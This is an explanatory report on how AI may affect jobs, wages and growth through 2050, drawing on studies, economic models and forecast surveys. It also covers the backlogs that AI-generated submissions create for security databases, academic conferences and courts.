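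The sum fails here because the losses were concentrated in particular towns that made furniture, clothing or toys, where most of the other employers depended on the factory workers' wages. Autor and colleagues revisited these places in *Places versus People* (2025), using records for individual workers up to 2019. After 2010, total employment in the affected areas more than recovered, but almost entirely because young adults and immigrants took their first US jobs there, largely in fairly low-paid services such as retail, hospitality and care. Few of the former factory workers moved into these jobs, and on average the workers who had been there when the imports arrived had not made up their lost earnings by 2019. People in these areas also became less likely to move away, the opposite of what economists' standard models predict.

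AI may spread its damage more widely than imports did, because every city has office workers. Big cities also have more kinds of other work than a town that depended on making furniture. A town that depends on one call centre wouldn't have that advantage. In any town, though, the average may recover even if the people who lost their jobs don't.

Britain's early industrialisation is the most discouraging precedent, because wages lagged behind output for about 60 years. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period *Engels' Pause* (2009), after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. By Allen's estimates, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Industrialisation eventually made British workers far better off, but the delay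 was longer than most working lives.

Historians dispute the size of the pause because it depends on the prices workers paid for bread, rent and clothes, and few good records of those survive. Wars with France and a fast-growing population also held wages down, so machines weren't the only cause. Still, the pause seriously weakens the argument that AI will be fine for workers because earlier technologies were. Even if AI eventually benefited workers, a transition that took 60 years would look bad for the whole period to 2046.

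### AI and jobs so far

The most detailed evidence on AI itself comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It finds no sign that AI has displaced workers across the whole economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

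Young workers have done much worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

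Firms in exposed occupations have hired fewer young people rather than firing them. Workers now leave or lose jobs less often than in 2022, in exposed and other occupations alike. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, not in those where they mostly use it for help, which fits the idea that AI is replacing junior work. If AI is the cause, layoff counts miss some of the harm, because they leave out graduates who never get a first job.

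It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. One rival explanation is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that higher rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Their August figures support this argument, because the gap between the most and least exposed occupations stays at about 18 points when they compare occupations equally sensitive to interest rates.

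Differences in education are harder to account for. The gap halves to about 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance in their data. The market for new graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. Exposed and unexposed occupations were also already diverging around the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

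Evidence from Denmark is more direct, because Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of each worker's earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, people who used chatbots earned the same and worked the same hours as similar people who didn't. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of workers in each of the 11 occupations they studied, which Humlum and Vestergaard chose because they expected AI to affect them first. The data rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction.

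Young Danes in exposed occupations have lost ground too, but employers who encouraged staff to use chatbots didn't cut young workers any more than other employers did. This is evidence against the view that AI explains the American decline, but it isn't decisive. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, before agents could do much useful work. Comparing firms also misses any effect that all of them share. A firm that bans chatbots may still hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work in a few years, or because it now buys the work from a supplier that uses AI.

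Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation since 2022, most often into IT support and office work. Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 points faster than those of other employed people. AI may therefore be helping some people into better jobs by giving them expertise they lacked. Too few users have switched so far to affect average earnings, and people who choose to switch aren't much like people who have to.

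The largest American estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Its November study, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too the jobs are missing because firms didn't hire, and the institute names AI only as a possible cause.

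AI can't have caused all of the fall in white-collar employment, which began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm had reorganised around it. Many firms had also hired too many office workers during the pandemic and were cutting back. Even if AI were the whole cause, 1.5 million jobs is about 0.9% of US workers over three and a half years, or roughly a quarter of a percent a year. That is slower than the 20-year transition, in which 1% of workers move each year, and close to the first year of the table in which displacement doubles, so we can't tell from it which of the two is happening.

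Call centres should be among the first places to show displacement, since AI can already answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs, which tracks workforces, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries. But in the Philippines, one of the main places they send this work, the industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

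Call-centre jobs can grow in the Philippines while falling worldwide. For example, a bank that uses AI to halve its call-centre staff in Ohio may move the remaining calls to Manila. The Philippine figure also includes firms that do other office work for foreign clients, such as bookkeeping, and it covers only one year. If AI keeps improving, it could later take over the calls that went to Manila, and the growth there would be temporary.

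Revelio also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who left went to other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Many therefore find work, as the optimists would expect, and lose income, as Pennsylvania's workers did. But Ramírez and colleagues put sales and office support among the occupations likely to shrink most in the United States over the next decade. If the same happens in these countries, many former call-centre workers will soon have to change jobs again.

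## Wages, the labour share and growth up to 2050

Short-run models leave out things that will affect whether a call-centre worker who changes jobs in 2028 still earns a decent wage in 2045. Korinek and colleagues' model stops at 2030 and assumes that AI does only office work, so in the model a displaced accountant can always become an electrician. That assumption is reasonable for a few years, but over 20 years robots might do the electrician's work too. Companies could also build far more machines and data centres, which usually raises wages because workers with better tools produce more. AI could take over research, which would speed up growth in the rest of the economy.

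Some economists who look as far ahead as 2050 find that wages rise for ever, and others find that they collapse. Most of them use similar models, in which the economy consists of tasks that people or machines can do. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about which tasks, if any, will still need people.

### If machines can do all human work

Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that wages are high today because labour is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and the population grew until most people earned just enough to survive. Since then, machines have multiplied much faster than people, and output and average pay in rich countries have risen about 20-fold. Korinek expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to end this period if robots can soon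 do the physical work as well. Another robot would then be as useful to an employer as another worker. If a cleaning robot cost $5 an hour to own and run, few employers would pay a cleaner much more than that.

Korinek considers scenarios in which machines can do all work within 20 years and within five, which means by 2044 and by 2029, counting from 2024. He thinks robots able to do any physical job will probably take more than five years to develop, so in the faster scenario AI would do desk work well before robots could do plumbing. Plumbers would do very well for a while, as manual workers do in the extreme scenario for 2030, where their wages rise by a third. In the slower scenario, robots and AI might catch up with people at about the same time. Office workers would then have no better-paid manual jobs to move to, but they would have had much longer to prepare.

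Korinek and Donghyun Suh model when wages would collapse in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and automation starts with the simplest. Wages can keep rising if there is always a more complex task for people to move to, but if there is a hardest task, wages collapse once machines can do it. The main argument that a hardest task exists is that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computing.

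Wages can also fall long before that, if automation outpaces investment. If machines learned to do half of all jobs in a year, everyone would compete for the other half before companies had built the equipment that makes those jobs pay well. With slower automation, investment could keep up. Korinek and Suh find that the range of possible wages widens as machines take over more tasks, so we could predict little about pay from knowing that AI can do 90% of tasks.

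Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that people could keep their pay even after full automation. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Compute is still finite at any moment, so a company that uses it to replace an accountant can't use it for something else. If that compute could produce $50,000 of other things, the accountant can earn $50,000. The accountant can still earn that much if AI becomes more efficient at everything, because replacing the accountant then takes less compute but each unit of compute is worth more. If AI becomes more efficient only at accounting, accountants' pay falls.

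If pay stops rising while the economy keeps growing, workers' share of income falls. Suppose workers get $60 of every $100 of income today and their pay stays there, while all other income grows by 20% a year. After ten years, total income is $308 and workers get about a fifth of it. After 20 years, it is $1,594 and they get less than 4%. Workers are no poorer than before, but almost all of the new income has gone to people who own compute.

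Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce today, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside it. Some workers could still lose a lot, even if workers as a group don't. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy. A farmer who lost a field to a data centre, for example, couldn't simply go back to farming. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both land and energy.

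Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance. In his model, AI eventually does some or all of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but only because those jobs pay too little to be worth using compute on.

The labour share approaches zero only in the very long run. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10^21 operations a second, using an estimate from 2023, and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. By these figures, the world's eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of its computers. If computer capacity doubled every year from 2023, it would match that of the brains between 2039 and 2046. The labour share could fall much sooner, because AI may need far less than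 a brain's worth of computing to do many jobs.

How quickly wages adjust to the cost of automated work depends on what is scarce. If companies know how to automate a job but lack compute, wages adjust gradually as compute accumulates. If they have plenty of compute but don't know how to automate the job, a single breakthrough can change wages suddenly. Electricians might earn very high wages until robots can rewire a house, then see their pay drop abruptly to the cost of using the robots.

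AI could also raise some workers' pay while lowering others'. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), pay falls for people whose work AI can do, such as translators and customer service staff. It rises in line with GDP for people AI can't replace, such as nurses, and faster than GDP for people who are needed to build AI, such as machine-learning engineers. If one company had a monopoly on AI, it would charge more, so displaced workers would lose less and the economy would grow less. The forecast for engineers looks less certain now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

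### One slow task out of ten

Full automation may not come by 2046. If even a few tasks still need people, those tasks could limit growth. Suppose renovating a house takes 100 hours, split evenly among ten tasks. AI and robots cut nine of the tasks to a hundredth of the time, or 0.9 hours in total, but rewiring still takes ten hours. The job now takes 10.9 hours, so the same workers can renovate about nine times as many houses. Even if the nine tasks took no time, they could renovate only ten times as many. Rewiring is now 92% of the work, so most of what customers pay for labour goes to the people who do the rewiring.

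This assumes that the painters and plasterers can all become electricians. If they can't, and the electricians were already busy, the town renovates no more houses than before, however cheap the other nine tasks become. The electricians get richer and the other tradespeople have no work. So retraining would affect how large the gains from AI are, as well as who gets them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole US economy. If AI could do a share s of the economy's work in unlimited quantities, and nothing else changed, GDP would be larger by a factor of

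(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of the cheap tasks can fully replace the scarce ones. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital can replace labour. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.3, unlimited software would make the country less than 1% richer. Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work is a third of GDP. If AI did an unlimited amount of it, the economy would grow by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3 and by half with σ at 0.5, and would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

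These figures hold the output of all other tasks constant, so they leave out any other work the displaced office workers might do. Labour gets about two-thirds of GDP, so in this example AI replaces half of all paid work. If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be nearly 50% instead of just under 20%. Some of them would surely move over 20 years. More machines in the remaining jobs would add to the gain.

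Machines also keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if they had stopped automating new tasks that year. In their projections, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under constant growth if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't become infinite in a real economy, but the result means that growth in the model keeps accelerating.

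Neither projection is very secure. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2% a year, while US growth averaged about 2.4% between 2021 and 2025. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people across US business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They call their numbers preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13% growth by 2040 for their fastest case, but the blogger expects at least 30% because automation may come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

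Bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of tasks, while a criminal with a very capable AI needs to break only one important thing, such as the financial system.

### Research that speeds itself up

Bottlenecks matter less if AI can find ways around them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the feedback loop inside AI companies to the whole economy. Research in one field, such as software, makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. If these two feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

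Two feedback loops can together keep growth accelerating even if each is too weak to do so alone. If a 10% improvement in technology led to another 6% through better research and another 5% through bigger research budgets, the combined 11% would be larger than the original improvement.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and within six years growth reaches a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so they disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how fast that will happen. Full automation of software research is closer, but automating 5% of the work elsewhere may be harder, because building a chip factory or running a drug trial takes time however well it is designed.

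Growth could also accelerate without automated research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Suppose a robot produces enough in two years, after upkeep, to pay for another robot. If owners reinvested everything, the number of robots would grow by 50% a year. If they reinvested a fifth, it would grow by 10%.

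Restrepo expects no growth explosion, because compute takes time to build. In his model, output ends up growing as fast as compute, or somewhat faster if AI also does science. Even so, if compute grew by 30% a year and ideas got harder to find at the rate Jones and Tonetti assume, his formula would give output growth of 40% a year once machines could do all the bottleneck work.

### What economists expect by 2050

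Most economists expect far less than 40%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the difference largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth. The most detailed record of economists' expectations comes from Karger and colleagues, who collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. Only two of the economists came from a group of well-known figures such as Nobel laureates.

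Respondents first judged how far AI would get by 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs labs that rapidly improve solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
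| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% probability, and the public gave it 18.1%. METR's 50% time horizon passed a full working day in February 2026, so AI may already be close to the slow scenario's standard for software, four years early. A separate panel that month gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts.

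The median forecasts for 2050 were:

| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
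| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

The labour share here starts below the 60% that Korinek and colleagues use because it comes from a different statistic. The rapid forecasts imply large changes, but the United States has seen similar figures before. Growth was somewhat above 3.5% after the Second World War, participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. Economists are also very unsure about the rapid scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation, according to Karger and colleagues.

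In these forecasts, rapid progress lowers workers' share of GDP but raises their total pay. GDP in 2050 is $54.7 trillion under rapid progress and $43.7 trillion under the overall forecast. Workers would get about $24.6 trillion (45%) in the first case and $21.9 trillion (50%) in the second. Total pay would be 13% higher, shared among a labour force about 6% smaller. But median household income is only 7% higher, so much of the gain would go to richer households.

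A 25% larger economy is a small gain if AI and robots can do most things better than people. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives about the same gain if 40% of GDP becomes free and nobody changes jobs. The economists must expect tight bottlenecks, slow adoption or both. In their written explanations, they cite shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and the decades that electricity took to raise productivity. They also expect office work to hold up much better than it does in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Under rapid progress, they expect white-collar jobs to stay at 20–21% of the labour force until 2050, while care and service jobs grow from 46% to 57%.

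### Why the experts disagree

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy. This disagreement accounted for 40% of the total variation in the economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, while disagreement about how capable AI would be accounted for only 0.2%. Almost all of the rest came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. For growth in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 19% and 0.3%. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued the opposite, that people disagree about the impact mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

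That result arises partly because the economists expect even rapid progress to add little to growth. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, an economist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another who gives it a 20% chance will differ by only 0.1 points in their overall forecasts. If it added 30 points, their forecasts would differ by three points. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also be disagreement about AI, since two people who read the same scenario could picture quite different robots.

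Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Someone looking at a chart showing growth mostly below 4% for decades will probably hesitate to write down 15%. The economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public disagreed about AI, but all forecast growth of 2.4% to 2.5% for 2030. They may have all started from the same chart, or they may have all known that growth in rich countries rarely changes much. The survey also ended before most of this year's progress in AI agents and mathematics.

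### Ageing and AI

Labour force participation would probably fall even without AI, because the population is ageing and older people are less likely to work. In a town of 100 adults, 22 of them over 65, participation is about 63% if 75% of the younger adults and 20% of the older ones are in the labour force. If the number over 65 rises to 27 and those two rates stay the same, participation falls to about 60% without anyone losing a job.

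To separate the effect of AI from other causes, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Labour force participation was 62% in February 2026. If AI progress is slow, the economists expect it to be 59.2% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute this fall of 2.8 points to ageing and other causes unrelated to AI. If progress is rapid, the economists expect 55%. The extra fall of 4.2 points is the estimated effect of AI and equals about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

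AI's share of the fall could be larger than that. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects labour force participation of about 62.2% in 2050, about the same as today. Compared with that projection, rapid AI progress would lower participation by 7.2 percentage points, or about 19 million people. The economists' forecasts for slow progress are lower than the budget office's projection, perhaps because they expect people to retire earlier or because their forecasts already include some job losses from AI.

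No statistic will cleanly separate the effects of AI and ageing, because AI may change when people retire. If a 62-year-old payroll clerk loses her job to AI in 2040 and never looks for another, she will look in the data like anyone else who left the labour force at about the usual age.

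## Institutions with more work than they can process

AI could overload courts, journals and software teams even if nobody lost a job to it. These institutions have to check what people send them, such as lawsuits, proofs and reports of security flaws. Writing one used to take days or weeks, which limited how many arrived. AI can cut that to minutes, but the number of judges, referees and engineers grows slowly because they take years to train and somebody has to pay them.

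### How a backlog grows

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a year and its referees can check 100. Submissions then double every year, while the referees' capacity grows by 10% a year:

| Year | Papers received | Papers checked | Backlog at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| 2 | 400 | 121 | 369 |
| 3 | 800 | 133 | 1,036 |

After three years, the backlog is about ten times what the referees could check in the starting year. Even if no more papers arrived, they would need nearly eight years to clear it at their latest pace. If submissions stayed at 800 a year, capacity would take another 19 years to catch up, and the backlog would grow the whole time. If submissions grew 30% a year instead of 100%, the backlog after three years would be only about one and a half times what the referees could check in the starting year.

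Few institutions let a queue get that long. Most turn work away, check it less carefully, or check only what looks urgent, so standards may fall while the queue stays short.

### More than 100,000 security flaws in a year

A public catalogue gives each known software flaw an identifying number, called a CVE. It gained 49,972 entries in 2025 (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026) and more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The 2026 count exceeded the forecasts of FIRST, an international association of security teams, which in February predicted about 59,000 for the year and by June had raised this to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

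The US standards agency NIST keeps a database that adds details to the catalogue, such as which products each flaw affects. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises those that could do the most widespread harm and no longer schedules work on the backlog from before March.

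Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and the models find possible flaws faster than people can review and fix them. By 2 November 2026, they had found 37,966, according to Anthropic's public ledger (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about one in eight. Anthropic says human review limits how quickly it can report the rest.

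The gap between possible flaws found and flaws fixed is widening. Around the start of September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes listed on Anthropic's dashboard. In the next two months, the models found about 11,800 more possible flaws and maintainers fixed about 200. At that pace, maintainers would need three to four years to fix the flaws Anthropic has already reported. This is a rough estimate, because fixes take time to appear and Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's totals didn't match.

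Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of security flaws, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January because AI-written reports were overwhelming his team. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a minor or moderate flaw in curl has had to post it publicly. The team handles only serious flaws in private, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

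Large companies have coped better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs for one release of its Firefox browser with the help of Anthropic's models, and Microsoft fixed more than a thousand flaws in November. They can pay engineers to keep up, which volunteer projects usually can't.

### Twice as many papers at STOC

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. The public list for 2027 has 1,665. Its programme committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member, compared with about eight if there were 800 papers.

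STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about having too many papers to discuss properly, more mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. For 2027, no author may submit more than five papers. Authors must give their names, make the paper public, disclose substantial use of AI, and send in a 20–30 minute video explaining the work.

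The limit of five papers per author didn't prevent the surge. STOC had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and it received more than 1,600 even with the rules in place. The limit probably affected only the few theorists who would otherwise have submitted more than five papers. The video requirement may do more in the long run, because an author has to spend hours learning a paper well enough to explain it, even if AI wrote it quickly.

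ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 20,000 submissions for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. It now lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major AI conference. This rule is easy to enforce, but it puts talented newcomers at a disadvantage.

Universities face the same problem when they hire, because many count papers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. In mathematics, Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges employers and journals to decide immediately which human activities will stay valuable and to reward those. Harlev is a PhD student, and students have the most to lose if the rules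 change after they have spent years following them.

Some of the extra work is good. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Stricter standards wouldn't reduce the work of understanding results like these.

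### Lawsuits without lawyers

A conference can limit submissions, but a court generally has to consider every lawsuit it receives. The best data come from a study of US federal courts by Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California, described in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. The study covers 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% of the cases involved people representing themselves, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%.

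These cases also generated 158% more documents and orders per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. To test whether AI was responsible, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The increase was also concentrated in areas where the documents follow a formula, such as consumer credit and foreclosure, and there was none in patent law.

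AI can multiply the filings that courts must process. A Minnesota man sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge, and his first, handwritten complaint failed in less than a month. He tried again with help from ChatGPT and Claude and submitted 50 additional filings, and clerks had to process each one before the court dismissed the case again (Thubron, *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*). A Washington state judge told Law360 that people who used to file one or two motions "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes" (*Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*).

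A backlog at one institution can also create work for another. In Vermont, federal lawsuits by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all of the increase came from people asking the court to make the US immigration agency act on long-delayed applications. Online guides explained how to draft the request with a free chatbot.

Federal cases aren't taking noticeably longer so far, which is the best evidence that courts aren't already overwhelmed. Judges and clerks may be keeping up by working longer hours or dismissing weak cases faster, but they can't do either indefinitely if filings keep rising. Shah warned that courts unable to manage the surge "will basically have to grind to a halt" (Futurism, *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*).

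In October, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). But some of the new litigants have good claims and could never afford a lawyer. Higher fees or stricter rules on form would keep them out too.

### Letting AI do the checking

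AI could also help check any extra work it creates. This works best in mathematics, where programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, can verify every step of a proof written in their own language. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) predicted that referees would be able to spend less time checking proofs and more time deciding whether a result deserves publication.

AI can also catch mistakes earlier. Before STOC's 2026 deadline, Google offered authors an automated review of their papers. According to Google's account, quoted in AI Central's *Fixing Science with AI*, the tool found a bug that authors had missed for months and that made their proof entirely wrong. Of about 120 people who answered a survey afterwards, 97% found the feedback helpful, though people who disliked the tool may have been less likely to answer.

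But people need to know more about a proof than whether it is correct. An OpenAI model recently disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that a certain kind of logic puzzle can't be solved much faster than by brute force. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that, although the Lean proof is public, a group that includes two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis is examining and explaining the result. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, so somebody has to work out which of their results still hold.

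Outside mathematics, no program can determine whether a check is right. Among the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A system that marks 45 of 50 reports urgent gives a maintainer little help in choosing which five to fix first.

AI may do better at reviewing papers. The political scientist Gary King and his Harvard colleague Steven Worthington found that language models outperformed human reviewers on many measures, at far lower cost. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks King and Worthington overclaimed, and describes a worry that an AI reviewer's instructions would lock in whatever views dominated a field at the time.

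Journal editors can already reject poor papers quickly, without sending them to reviewers. When submissions to *Security Studies* doubled or tripled, the editor rejected 75% of them this way, so the workload for other editors grew only slightly. Hegemon's *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, by a former associate editor of the journal, warns that this worked because the AI papers were obviously bad. It won't help against hundreds of competent but unimportant papers.

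Partial automation also helps only temporarily. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of each check, the same staff could handle ten times as many. With intake doubling every year and staff growing by 10%, they would fall behind again in just under four years. To keep up for longer, an institution would have to keep reducing the human share of each check, eventually to almost nothing. That may be acceptable for checking a proof in Lean, but it is much harder to accept for a ruling on whether someone loses their home.

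Intake can't keep doubling for 20 years either, because people have only so many disputes and a program contains a limited number of flaws. Fixing most of the old flaws could eventually leave software safer than before, provided AI doesn't introduce new ones faster than people fix them.

### The few flaws that attackers use

Another reply is that most of the extra work can safely wait. Throughout 2026, attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of new flaws, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. Flaws found with AI are no more dangerous than the rest, since attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 by mid-year. In June, FIRST's researchers concluded that the amount of urgent patching would stay flat.

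The number of exploited software flaws has grown because the total number of flaws has grown while the share exploited has held steady. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025 and 1,363 by mid-November 2026 (VulnCheck, 2026). It added 495 in the first half of 2026 and nearly 870 in the next four and a half months, more than twice the monthly rate.

Attackers are also moving faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. After VulnCheck published flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigeration, someone tried to exploit one within two hours. Defenders now have less time to sort through all 100,000 flaws and find the dangerous ones.

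Defenders still have some advantages. Patrick Garrity argues that AI has so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The right response to a flood of reports is to deal with the most dangerous flaws first. In June, the US cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines for patching and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers already use and machines that anyone can reach over the internet.

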